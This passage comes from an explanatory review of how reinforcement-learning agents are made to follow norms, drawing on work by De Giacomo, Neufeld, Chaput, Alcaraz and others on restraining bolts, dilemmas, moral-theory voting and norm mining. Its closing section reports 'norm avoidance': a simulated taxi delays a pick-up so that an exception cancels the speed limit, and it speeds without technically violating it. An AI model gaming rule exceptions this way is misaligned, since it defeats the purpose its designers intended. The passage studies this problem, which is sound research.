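So far, the agent could tell from its current state and action whether it was breaking a norm, but many norms depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a household that draws energy from the micro-grid during a shortage has to give some back before midnight. At midnight, its battery charge and the time can be the same whether or not it drew any energy, so a Q-table indexed by those observations cannot distinguish a violation from compliance.

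De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, solve this with a device named after the one that owners fit to droids in *Star Wars* to restrict their behaviour. The designer writes the rule in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. For the household, it could have three:

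- Clear: the household owes nothing. If it draws energy during a shortage, the automaton moves to "owing".
- Owing: if the household gives energy back, the automaton returns to "clear". If midnight comes first, it moves to "violated".
- Violated: the household has missed the deadline.

The agent observes the automaton's state along with its usual observations. The combined state contains all the history needed to apply the rule, so ordinary Q-learning works again. But this makes the table larger. If the agent had 144 rows, as in Chaput's smart grid, a norm that can be either "clear" or "owing" would double them to 288. Ten such norms would require 147,456 rows.

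The agent and the bolt can also perceive different things. In one experiment by De Giacomo and colleagues, an agent plays Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The agent observes only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt observes the bricks and rewards the agent for clearing the columns from left to right. An agent that could also shoot at the bricks learned to do this in a five-minute run. One that could only move the paddle was given an hour. In another experiment, a robot learned to visit coloured cells in a prescribed order. De Giacomo and colleagues set the time limits long enough for the agent always to find a policy that satisfied the rule, so these experiments show that the method can work but not how often it might fail.

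They also prove that the agent can learn the best policy without observing what the bolt observes. However, the proof assumes that once the agent knows its own state and the automaton's, the hidden facts do not help predict what happens next. This assumption can fail, as in their example of a party robot that must not serve alcohol to minors, where only the bolt can perceive the guests' ages. The robot can learn where not to serve alcohol if the guests stay in place, but if a teenager and an adult swap places, it cannot tell until it serves the wrong drink and the bolt reacts.

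### From rewards for compliance to penalties for violations

A restraining bolt rewards the agent for satisfying a rule. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld and colleagues instead penalized the agent for breaking one, because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm does not apply. If a household earned a point for every step in which it did not break the rule about shortages, it could collect points by prolonging its task. With penalties, a step without a violation earns nothing, so the household gains nothing by delaying.

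The automaton must also reset after each penalty, because an agent can break the same norm more than once. When the household misses its midnight deadline, it receives the penalty and the automaton returns to "clear". Other norms, such as a duty to keep the battery above a minimum until the shortage ends, remain in force after a violation. For these, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so each further step below the minimum brings another penalty.

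These normative restraining bolts subtract the penalties from the task reward, so the agent needs only one Q-function. This removes the mismatch between Q_R and the policy the agent follows, but it brings back the problem of choosing weights. According to AIhub, a site that publishes summaries of AI research, designers had to find the weights by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever the norms changed, and they had no guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations.

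*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) addresses all three problems by treating each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates penalties large enough for a weighted sum of the objectives to enforce that ranking lexicographically.

The calculation is feasible only for fairly small problems. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combine the bolts with neural networks and search for suitable penalties by training agents on sampled penalty values. They test this on a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets and two ghosts.

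Neufeld and colleagues also give up strict priority. They explain that when some risk of breaking the most important norm is unavoidable, a strictly ranked agent may ignore its task and every lesser norm to avoid a slight increase in that risk. The motionless Pac-Man of 2022 behaved in much this way. They instead let the designer define a measure of a policy's overall quality, so that a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight loss on a major one. They report better overall performance as a result, but the designer now has to decide how large an improvement is enough, a judgment that lexicographic selection was meant to avoid.

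## Conflicts between values and between people

A designer who ranks norms or weights rewards settles every conflict before the agent starts work. Three other methods leave more to be decided later. Chaput's agents ask their user what to do, an advisor called Jiminy uses a debate between stakeholders, and Ecoffet and Lehman use a vote among moral theories.

### Recognising a dilemma

An agent may not detect a dilemma when the judges' scores are merged into one reward. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of the 2022 thesis, Chaput therefore gives the agent each judge's score separately. The agent learns one Q-value per moral value for each action.

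In a simplified example with invented numbers, a household has three possible actions on a winter evening, and a perfect action would have a Q-value of 10 on both values.

| Action | Comfort | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Heat fully, buying from the national grid | 9 | 4 |
| Heat moderately, using the battery | 7 | 6 |
| Heat lightly, buying from the national grid | 6 | 4 |

The first two actions have the same average, 6.5, so a single reward would hide the choice between them. Chaput's agent proceeds as follows:

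1. It discards any action that another one beats, meaning that the other is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This removes light heating. The actions that remain are called the Pareto front.
2. It divides each remaining Q-value by the best attainable one. Full heating reaches 90% on comfort and 40% on sustainability, and moderate heating reaches 70% and 60%.
3. It compares these percentages with thresholds that the user has set. If no action meets all of them, the situation is a dilemma.

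A user who demands 80% on comfort and 50% on sustainability has a dilemma here, because each action fails one threshold. If the user accepted 70% on comfort, moderate heating would meet both thresholds, and the agent would choose it without asking.

The agent must also learn the highest attainable Q-value, because Q-values keep growing during training. It does this with a second table, updated as if every reward had been a perfect 1. In Chaput's illustration, a Q-value of 6 is good after 5,000 steps, when the maximum is about 7, but mediocre after 10,000 steps, when the maximum is about 11.

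Chaput first tried using no thresholds and called a situation a dilemma whenever more than one action remained after step 1. In early experiments, this made every situation a dilemma. With four values measured on a continuous scale, an action that scores 0.9 on all of them does not beat one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest.

The order of the steps can still produce a false alarm. Suppose one action has a Q-value of 7 out of a possible 11 on both values, and a less practised action has 6 out of a possible 7. Step 1 removes the second action because it has lower Q-values. But the second action reaches 86% of its maximum and the first only 64%, so with thresholds of 80% the agent reports a dilemma even though the action it removed was acceptable. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) avoids this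 by testing every action against the thresholds. It also lets users join thresholds with "or", such as 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being.

### Asking once and reusing the answer

When the agent finds a dilemma, it shows the user the remaining options, and the user picks one. The user also sets lower and upper bounds for each of the eleven observations, for instance between 6 and 11 in the evening with the battery at least half full. Chaput calls these bounds a context. In any later dilemma that falls within them, the agent repeats the chosen action without asking.

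Chaput tried to group dilemmas automatically before leaving the task to users. Grouping situations that the agent's maps classified identically still left 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps. A clustering algorithm also created far too many groups. Chaput doubted that distance was the right measure, since a drop in comfort from 50% to 49% might matter to a user, while a shift from 2:00 to 2:01 does not.

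Unlike the user's bounds, the identical classifications guaranteed that the agent would have the same options each time. Within a user's bounds, the options can change, and the agent doesn't check whether the stored action is still a good one. If the user chose to heat from a full battery and made the context too broad, the agent will try the same thing with an empty battery, even if another action is now better on every value.

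The system also has to filter out options that aren't worth offering. Before deployment, five agents explore the smart grid. One gives all four values equal weight, and each of the others gives 90% of the weight to a single value. They always try the action they have tried least often in the current situation, so that the Q-values are equally reliable. Each agent contributes nine actions, for a total of 45. In the 2023 tests, removing actions that another action beat left 16 on average, and then removing near-duplicates left four.

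After this phase, Chaput freezes what the agent has learned, so the agent can no longer adapt if the judges or the environment change. This loses the main strength of the underlying Q-SOM learner. Chaput suggests alternating between exploration and use.

### Forty-two questions

Chaput tested the method over 10,000 steps and was its only user. The agent asked 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. The second context covered about 400 of the later situations and the third about 800. In 2023, Chaput and colleagues reported the same number of questions, with one of the authors as the user.

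Forty-two questions are few for a year of hourly decisions, but the number depends on how broadly the user defines the contexts. A user who set every bound to its limit would be asked one question and then get the same action every time. Neither publication reports a test of whether the user still agrees with the repeated choices, which would be useful. The thesis chapter describes three artificial users for such a test, including a "flexible ecologist" who favours sustainability as long as comfort stays above a threshold, but its results cover only Chaput's own session.

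The session also did not test the detection of dilemmas, because Chaput had set the thresholds so high that all 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas. An agent that skipped the three-step procedure above and called everything a dilemma would have asked the same 42 questions.

A second experiment from 2023 suggests why acceptable actions were scarce. Chaput and colleagues generated 20 random sets of weights and used each set to choose among the learned actions for 10,000 steps. Every set scored almost perfectly on at least one value, but all scored around 0.2 on environmental sustainability. The low scores are surprising because AJAR's agents had averaged above 0.9 even when their reward was the lowest of the four judges' scores. If the judges were the same, good actions existed and the agents failed to find them while exploring. Chaput and colleagues agree that the exploration could have been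 better.

The method cannot distinguish such a gap in training from a real moral conflict, because in both cases no known action meets the thresholds. The user then has to choose between options that may all be unnecessarily bad. Chaput warns that users who learn how badly the agent does on a value may lower their expectations to match.

*Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines* (Chaput, 2025) summarises a later questionnaire in which other people tried the approach. Respondents configured the system and went through four invented situations. They struggled to set thresholds because they had to choose numbers without any situation in mind. Asked whether they were happy for a situation to count as a dilemma, they gave 75 positive answers and 17 negative ones. One respondent wrote "It's not a dictatorship", and another said they had better things to do than settle dilemmas.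 Because each respondent went through four situations, the 92 answers could come from as few as 23 people, none of whom experienced the effects of the agent's decisions.

Later work from the same group has moved towards the wider problem of learning from preferences. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) review existing methods in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* and report no new experiment. They want an ethical agent to serve its user, adapt to changing values, follow norms and take account of other agents, and they credit the dilemma method only with serving the user. They also note that a user's preferences can conflict with the norms the agent should follow. *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, a summary from LIRIS, the computing laboratory in Lyon, describes methods for preferences that change over time and for users who do not accept a gain on one value as compensation for a loss on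 another. It uses the smart grid as a case study of how hard ethical alignment is to evaluate.

### A debate between stakeholders

Chaput's agent consults only its own user, but a household that buys or hoards energy affects its neighbours. Jiminy, the moral advisor that Alcaraz describes and π-NoCCHIO builds on, involves several stakeholders in each decision. Each stakeholder has a model containing its norms, and the advisor takes up to three steps to resolve a conflict.

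Suppose a smart home detects cannabis smoke in a teenager's bedroom, in a country where the drug is normally illegal. It can call the police, tell the parents or do nothing. In this simplified version, the law's model contains an invented norm that offences should be reported, and the manufacturer's model contains an invented norm that sensor data should stay in the home. The family's model supplies facts about the residents.

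1. **The stakeholders' arguments meet in one graph.** "There has been an offence, so call the police" and "sensor data must stay in the home, so don't call" attack each other. With nothing else in the graph, the grounded extension contains neither. But if the family's model adds that a doctor prescribed the cannabis, this defeats the argument for calling. The manufacturer's argument then stands, and the home does not call the police.
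2. **If the debate settles nothing, the advisor pools the norms.** Suppose there is no prescription. The law's model contains a rule that telling a minor's guardians counts as reporting a first offence, but it has no information about who lives in the home. The family's model identifies the smoker as a minor and the parents as the guardians. Together they yield a new argument for telling the parents, which satisfies the law and keeps the data at home.
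3. **If the conflict remains, rules of precedence decide.** The smoker might be an adult lodger, so that the rule about guardians does not help. A rule could then put the law first if anyone is in danger and the manufacturer first otherwise.

A vote among the three models would not have produced the solution in step 2, because none of them generated it alone. The surviving arguments also serve as an explanation of what the home did.

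However, a stakeholder can only win with arguments that someone has written into its model. The family in this example has one model, although the parents and the teenager want different things and the teenager might have had a good reply about privacy. Designers therefore influence the outcome when they decide who counts as a separate stakeholder. A manufacturer that writes its own model could also fill it with arguments that serve its business, and in a grounded extension a single unanswered argument can be enough to decide the outcome. Combining norms may also create new conflicts between rules that were harmless separately.

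### Letting moral theories vote

People may also disagree about what makes an action right. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, while deontologists judge them by rules, and many deontologists hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman build agents that divide their confidence between such theories. Each theory's share is called its credence, and the credences add up to 1.

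A credence-weighted sum of the theories' rewards depends on how each theory's rewards are scaled, as any weighted sum does. In the trolley problem, diverting the trolley from five people towards one scores −1 under utilitarianism, and doing nothing scores −5. Under deontology, diverting it scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. The agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 20%. If the designer changes deontology's −1 to −10, which expresses the same preference, the required credence rises to 71%.

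Ecoffet and Lehman propose two training methods that do not depend on the units each theory uses. In Nash voting, each theory has its own learner, and all learners get the same budget of votes for an episode. At every step, each learner can cast votes for or against each action. The program multiplies these votes by the theory's credence and chooses the action with the highest total. The learners train against each other, each optimizing for the best outcome by its own theory's standard.

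In variance voting, the theories cannot choose their votes. The program computes them from each theory's Q-values:

vote = credence · (Q-value − average Q-value in this state) / typical spread

The typical spread is the square root of the variance between actions, averaged over the states the agent meets. If a designer multiplies a theory's scores by ten, the spread also grows tenfold and the votes stay the same. The program averages over states because, if it divided by the spread in the current state alone, a theory's votes would be as strong over a trivial matter as over a disaster.

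As with lexicographic selection, each theory's Q-values must be based on the action the agent will actually take next, which here is the action that wins the vote.

### What the trolley tests showed

The tests used small grid worlds with between one and ten people in the trolley's path. With a single trolley, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were in danger, because each theory had only one decision to influence and used its whole voting budget on it. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row on one budget, the theories kept some votes for a possibly more serious second case, and the number of people then affected the outcome.

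In another test, the agent could also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, and diverting it would harm two people. The table shows the scores when ten people are in the trolley's path. The numbers in brackets are the votes under variance voting, before multiplication by credence. The spreads come from a simplified calculation that covers only this decision and treats every number of people from one to ten as equally likely.

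| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 (1.46) | −2 (1.02) | −10 (−2.48) |
| Deontology | −4 (−1.37) | −1 (0.39) | 0 (0.98) |
| Total at equal credence | 0.04 | 0.71 | −0.75 |

Diverting the trolley is not the best option under either theory, but it is tolerable under both, and it wins when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 14% and 80%. The trained agents also chose this compromise when the credences were similar. Under Nash voting they almost never did, because a slightly higher credence was always enough for a theory's top option to win. Even then, they sometimes compromised if the learners had trained without information about which theory they would face.

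Variance voting has its own weakness, because adding a bad option can change its decision even if nobody would choose that option. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simple trolley problem, with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. It was never the best option under either theory, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extra action increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores far more than deontology's, which weakens the utilitarian vote on the other actions. By the same simplified calculation, with five people in danger, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from 57% to 89%. Adding the action did not affect Nash voting in this way.

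No adjustment is likely to remove every such flaw. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, proves that a deterministic voting system without a dictator must sometimes either choose an option that every voter likes less than another or let an irrelevant option change the result. Drawing a theory at random avoids the theorem, but the agent would eventually follow a theory with a credence of 0.1% and do something catastrophic by the standards of all the others.

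The experiments were meant to demonstrate these properties, and they do so clearly. They are weaker evidence that the training is reliable, because Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once and Nash voting was often unstable.

### What each method asks of people

The dilemma method requires the most input from users. Besides the thresholds, each context needs 22 bounds, so 42 contexts involve up to 924 settings, although a user can leave many of them at their limits. The prototype also waits for the user to answer, even in the middle of the night. Chaput suggests that the agent could act on a default and save the question for later.

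Jiminy needs no input from residents while it runs, but someone has to write down each stakeholder's norms and keep them up to date. A voting agent needs only a credence in each theory from its owner, and Ecoffet and Lehman show how to train it so that the owner can change the credences without retraining. But few people could say whether they are 40% or 60% confident in utilitarianism, though most can say whether they would rather be warm or save energy tonight. The designer must also score every action under each theory, which is easy in a trolley problem but much harder in a neighbourhood.

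All three avoid a fixed exchange rate between values, though not completely. Chaput's thresholds treat each value separately, but when several actions pass, the agent adds up each one's Q-values and picks the action with the highest total, which brings back a fixed exchange rate among acceptable actions. A threshold of 80% also means little unless the user knows how leniently the judge scores. Jiminy needs no numbers, but its precedence rules serve the same purpose as weights. Variance voting replaces the exchange rate with a convention about equal influence, and the doomsday test shows that this convention can be as arbitrary as a choice of units.

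These approaches differ most in who controls the outcome. Chaput lets each user decide for their own agent, which respects differences between households but gives neighbours no say when one household puts its own comfort first. Jiminy represents others only if the designer has recognised them as stakeholders. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the credences used in voting could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. If they come from a survey, a theory with 51% support could win every isolated decision under Nash voting, leaving the other 49% with no influence on the results.

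Even the way a designer counts theories can change which one wins. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. The voting system divides the budget in proportion to credence and makes each additional vote use more of the budget than the last. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer then splits deontology into two variants with 20% each, which agree about the case at hand, their combined vote is 0.89 and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

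## Where the rules and the symbols come from

Thresholds, precedence rules and votes settle conflicts between norms someone has already written, using facts a program has established. If a norm or fact is wrong, the learner still receives an ordinary reward or penalty and cannot detect the mistake.

### From observations to facts

In π-NoCCHIO, the architecture used in the taxi experiments, a function converts the raw state into a set of true statements before any argument begins. Alcaraz describes three ways to write this function.

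The simplest source is a hand-written threshold. The thesis's illustration labels the taxi as speeding if its speed is at or above the limit. Anyone can read and check this rule, and checking it reveals a mistake. A taxi driving at exactly 50 kph in a 50 kph zone would count as speeding, although the thesis's worked example treats that speed as compliant. With this label, driving at 50 kph would have a Q_V of −1, so the taxi would choose 30 kph, with an expected reward of 40 instead of 60.

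For the smart grid, ethicsai provides a helper function that turns the simulator's state into named quantities such as comfort, but each judge's designer sets the thresholds. One designer can therefore count a building as comfortable at 0.8 and another at 0.9.

The second option is a function that generates many facts at once. For example, it might count the cars near the taxi and return "two cars nearby" and "at most five cars nearby". Alcaraz recommends producing as many facts as possible without guessing how they will be used, and letting each stakeholder's designer pick the relevant ones. A taxi company and the police could then define "no traffic" differently without changing the function.

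The third option is another AI system, such as a trained classifier or a large language model, which extracts facts from images, sound, text or maps. Alcaraz warns that this needs more computing power and is harder to set up. It also makes the judge less transparent, because people can still read its rules but can't read the network that supplies the facts, only test it.

### How a wrong label changes what the agent learns

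In the taxi example, stopping on the road received a verdict of −1 because the argument "parking spot near" cancelled the exception for taxis. That argument holds if there is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. If a classifier miscounts the free spaces in an almost empty car park and reports nine, the argument no longer holds. The taxi exception then defeats the norm and the verdict becomes 0, even though the judge applied the rules correctly.

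If the classifier always makes this mistake, the Q_V for stopping settles at 0. In the earlier example, stopping had a Q_R of 100 and driving on at 50 kph had a Q_R of 60. Nothing now rules out stopping, so the taxi learns to stop on the road.

The effect of occasional errors depends on how the agent uses the verdicts. The table compares strict priority for norms with a penalty of 42 points per violation, just above the 40 needed to make the taxi drive on. It assumes that driving on never breaks a norm.

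| Classifier error | Strict priority | Penalty of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a real car park 10% of the time | Q_V is −0.9, so the taxi still drives on | The expected penalty falls to 37.8, so the taxi stops illegally |
| Reports a car park that isn't there 1% of the time | Q_V is −0.01, so the taxi refuses a legal stop | The expected penalty is 0.42, so the taxi stops, as it should |

Strict priority works well when violations are missed but badly when there are false alarms. A tolerance margin of 0.05 would cover the 1% of false alarms, but it would also allow real risks of the same size.

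A missing fact can also create an argument. The taxi company's model treats the taxi as off duty, and cancels the taxi exception, whenever "in service" is not among the facts. If the program fails to detect that the taxi is in service, the taxi gets a penalty for a legal stop.

Some classifier errors don't affect the verdict. In a city, the argument that speed limits have no exceptions there already defeats the taxi company's argument about empty roads, so mislabeling the traffic makes no difference. But the example uses nine facts, and if a classifier gets each right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right only 63% of the time. Designers therefore need to know how accurate the classifier is on the facts that decide verdicts.

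Errors made during training also persist, because the finished taxi runs without its judge. Repairing the classifier does not change the taxi's behaviour until someone retrains the taxi, whereas a normative supervisor would use the corrected facts at the next step. Investigators could also miss the error if they reconnected the stakeholders' models after an accident but used the same count of nine spaces, because the models would again detect no violation.

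The simulators for Alcaraz's taxi grid and Neufeld's Pac-Man report positions exactly, so the results do not show how these agents would perform with a faulty classifier. Alcaraz considers extracting symbols from continuous environments a long-standing problem in AI that makes π-NoCCHIO difficult to add to existing systems.

### Designers, experts and the public

Designers wrote the rules in most of the systems described so far. This is quick, but the agent inherits their blind spots. In *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, Chaput says that outsiders should take part, including domain experts and interested citizens. An industrial partner, Ubiant, helped make the smart grid realistic, but the designers chose its moral values on their own.

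Chaput expects the main difficulty to be finding common ground. Different cultures define fairness differently, and AI experts have no special authority to choose between the definitions. A definition from people without technical training may be too abstract to program. The participants also need a simplified account of the system, but if it is too simple, they may believe that the system never makes mistakes.

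Consultation is better suited to choosing values than to checking rules. People at a public meeting might agree that energy should make comfort more equal, and still not notice that LAJIMA's inclusiveness rules give an agent the same score whatever it does. Someone with technical knowledge would have to test whether the rules do what those people wanted.

Alcaraz points out that a manufacturer may be able to pay for a detailed argumentation graph, while ordinary users often lack the time and expertise to write one and may overlook something critical. Correcting an agent one case at a time, as Baum and colleagues propose, requires less of them. Another option is to extract the rules from records of what people do or write.

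### Finding norms in behaviour and documents

Norm mining is the automatic detection of norms in data. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026), in *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, reviewed 35 studies of it from 2009 to 2024. The methods differ in what they need and where they fail:

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting common behaviour | Records of many agents | Mistakes habits for norms |
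| Treating rare behaviour as forbidden | Records and a small set of possible actions | Cannot separate forbidden actions from irrelevant ones |
| Comparing behaviour with plans for reaching a goal | A model of the task | Unusable if no such model exists |
| Trial and error | Visible punishments or warnings | Breaks norms to find them, and misses any it never triggers |
| Reading laws, contracts or messages | Text in a familiar language and style | Misses norms that people follow but never state |

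Suppose 95% of households store energy at noon because their solar panels produce the most then. A program that reports any behaviour shared by more than 90% of households as a norm would report a duty to store energy at noon. A judge using this rule would then penalise a household for using its own solar power to cook lunch.

Inferring prohibitions from rarity is even riskier. In the small smart grid neighbourhood, each of the 26 agents has about 10¹⁸ possible actions, but over 10,000 steps they take only 260,000 actions in total. A program that treated every unobserved action as forbidden would ban almost everything.

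Bayesian methods are more careful because they compare how well the data fit a world with the norm and a world without it. Suppose 5% of people would cross a lawn if crossing were forbidden, and 30% if it were allowed. If 20 people pass and nobody crosses, the odds shift towards a prohibition by a factor of (0.95 / 0.70)²⁰, or about 450. But if the grass is wet and only 5% would cross even if it were allowed, the same observation is no evidence of a prohibition. The result depends on knowing how people would behave without the norm.

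Other people's reactions are better evidence. If neighbours complain when a household does not store energy, storing it is probably more than a habit. But Alcaraz and colleagues note that people follow some norms without any visible punishment. And if everyone complies, there are no violations to punish.

The experimental evidence is limited. Of the 35 studies, six report no experimental results and 13 use only toy examples. One study that uses real data presents Norms Miner, a tool that extracts norms from software bug reports with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74. About 27 of every 100 norms it reports are wrong, so a judge that used its output unchecked would enforce many false rules. It also misses about 26 of every 100 real norms.

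For π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz recommends methods that can separate personal norms from shared ones. In Alcaraz's view, they don't need to track changing norms, because the mining happens only once. This makes it easier to choose a method, but if the norms change later, someone has to mine them again and retrain the agent.

### Learning exceptions with ARIA

Norm mining may find the norm against stopping on the road but miss its exceptions. Alcaraz's thesis uses an algorithm called ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star) to learn when a known norm applies.

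ARIA takes a table of past situations as input. Each row lists attributes, such as the type of vehicle, and a yes-or-no label, which here would record whether the norm applied. ARIA first divides continuous attributes into intervals. Each pair of attribute and value, such as "vehicle = taxi", is then a possible argument.

The output is an argumentation graph with the norm as its target. ARIA evaluates this graph the way an AJAR judge does, and predicts that the norm applies if the grounded extension contains the target. The graph can also include an argument called λ, which is always true and can attack only the target. Any argument that attacks λ therefore counts in the target's favour.

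ARIA searches for a good graph as follows:

1. It starts with the target alone.
2. It generates the graphs that differ from the current one by a single attack, leaving out self-attacks, mutual attacks and attacks with no path to the target.
3. It scores each graph, with lower scores being better:

   score = wrong predictions + attacks / (possible arguments)²

4. It continues from the most promising graph until one is perfect or it reaches a limit on the number of iterations.

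The second term of the score is always less than 1, so ARIA selects the graph with fewer errors and uses the number of attacks only to break ties.

Suppose the table has 100 rows. The norm applied to 40 private cars and to 15 taxis with parking nearby, but not to 45 taxis without parking. The target alone predicts that the norm always applies, which gives 45 errors. Adding an attack from "vehicle = taxi" on the norm reduces the errors to 15. Adding an attack from "parking near" on "vehicle = taxi" reduces them to 0, and the search ends with the graph a designer would have drawn.

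To save time, ARIA abandons a branch if a new attack makes no difference to the correctness of its predictions. With 15 taxis of each kind, however, the first attack would correct 15 errors and introduce 15 others. If ARIA compares only the totals, it would abandon this branch one step before the perfect graph, though it might still reach that graph by another route.

Other methods also learn arguments from data. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) treats every past case as an argument that attacks the cases to which it is an exception. The resulting graph grows with the number of cases, while the number of possible arguments in ARIA depends on the attributes and their values. *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments* (2022) describes several earlier algorithms, including DefGen, which searches large data sets for rules that can have exceptions.

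### ARIA's accuracy and limits

Alcaraz compared three versions of ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The n-ARIA version adds arguments that hold when a fact is missing, and the bipolar version lets arguments support as well as attack each other. Alcaraz trained each method on 70% of the data, and the table gives its average percentage accuracy on the rest over ten runs.

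| Data set | SVM | ARIA | n-ARIA | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

ARIA averages 91.5% accuracy and the SVM 89.5%, but ARIA leads only because of the heart disease data. On the other data sets, the SVM averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%, so ARIA's readable graphs seem to reduce accuracy there by about two percentage points. The SVM's 57.8% on the heart disease data is suspiciously low, since always giving the more common of two answers would score at least 50%. SVMs are sensitive to the scale of their inputs, so unscaled measurements might explain the low score.

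None of these data sets concerns norms. For a moral example, Alcaraz used 200 records from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. ARIA's graph reached 98.4% accuracy on the test data. In one scenario, its output was to spare two people crossing legally rather than five crossing illegally. But the symbols in the records show only whether one outcome involves more, fewer or the same number of people, so the output would be the same with five hundred people instead of five.

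Behavioural data also make it hard to tell an exception from a violation. If drivers often speed when they are late and the labels record only what they did, ARIA will learn that being late cancels the speed limit. High accuracy would then mean that ARIA had reproduced the drivers' violations. Avoiding this would require labels that record whether people thought the norm applied, which means asking them.

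Combining data from groups that disagree causes another problem. If 60% of people think taxis may stop near a car park and 40% think they may not, a graph that minimises errors encodes the majority view. Alcaraz calls for ways to detect such groups automatically. Alcaraz also cites research showing that people do not hold humans and artificial agents to the same moral standards, so even a perfect model of human norms might be the wrong one for a machine.

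Alcaraz tested ARIA separately from the taxi, whose argumentation graphs were written by hand. It is therefore still unknown how well an agent would behave after training on a graph from ARIA.

### Language models as a source of facts and rules

Alcaraz suggests that large language models could do more in this process than extract facts. They could organise the arguments for and against a norm, or debate on behalf of stakeholders and raise points that nobody anticipated during design. A formal transcript of the debate would let others verify its grounds.

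Research on norm mining had hardly begun to use language models by 2024. Alcaraz and colleagues reviewed 35 studies and found only two that used them, and their review gives no error rates for either. They expect language models to help most with contracts, laws and conversations, where older methods depend on particular wording.

Errors in rules are easier to catch than errors in facts. If a language model writes 30 rules before training, a person can read them all. If it labels every state during the taxi's 2 million training steps, a 1% error rate would produce 20,000 wrong labels, too many to find by hand. Designers could check a random sample instead. If 300 labels contained no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the overall error rate was below 1%. But if the model failed only when car parks were in shadow, and this happened in one step out of 1,000, the sample would probably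 contain no such case.

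## When agents keep the rules but defeat their purpose

One of Alcaraz's simulated taxis learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger. Under the taxi company's rules, a taxi that carries a passenger in the evening counts as late, and lateness cancels the norm against speeding. The facts were correct and the judge applied the rules properly, so the taxi finished with no violations and the highest possible reward.

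This happened in the Taxi-B world, where time costs nothing until the taxi has a passenger. The taxi's total fits one pick-up at the parking spot, one delivery and nine fast steps:

45 + 100 − 9 · 0.5 = 140.5

If the taxi had taken the same nine steps at the legal speed, it would have lost 1 point per step instead of 0.5 and finished with 136 points. It therefore gained 4.5 points by keeping its passenger waiting.

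Putting norms strictly ahead of reward does not prevent this. Setting off at once and waiting both have a Q_V of 0, because neither leads to a violation. The choice then depends on Q_R, which is higher for waiting.

The taxi delivered its passenger but defeated the purpose of the speed limit and its exception. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and treats it as a separate problem from ordinary reward hacking, in which the agent does the real task badly, although an agent can do both at once. Norm avoidance arises only when norms have conditions or exceptions. Under an absolute ban on speeding, an agent can only obey or disobey. If the ban has an exception, the agent can also change the situation so that the ban no longer applies. A learner can discover this by trial and error without knowing the rule.

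As another example, suppose a norm forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it, which it may eat in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ghosts and eating them.

### The definition and its two excuses

Alcaraz's definition depends on the difference between non-compliance and violation. An agent fails to comply whenever it does what a norm forbids, even if an exception has cancelled the norm. It commits a violation only if the norm is still in force. Norm avoidance is non-compliance with a cancelled norm when the agent has neither of these excuses:

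- An outside cause cancelled the norm, and no route to the agent's goal complies with it.
- The norm lapsed while the agent was on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no other compliant route would have left the norm in force.

As printed, the definition counts a step as norm avoidance if either condition fails, so an agent would have to meet both to be excused. The thesis's examples show that meeting one is enough. For example, a car may drive on the pavement to get past an obstacle it did not cause, although the car has no second goal.

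Neither excuse applies to the taxi. It doesn't control when evening comes, but it chose to start its journey then. It could have delivered the passenger at the legal speed, and no other goal required it to wait.

### When avoiding a norm is acceptable

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose around the world, partly because owners could go outside to walk their dogs. Walking a dog was norm avoidance if the person got it to get around the lockdown, but not if they already had a dog or wanted one anyway. A law against the loophole would also stop dog lovers from adopting, and people can lie about their motives. Alcaraz holds artificial agents to a higher standard because they have no right to use loopholes and no insincere intentions. The claim about intentions is reasonable for the agents in the thesis, because the designer wrote the list of goals they follow.

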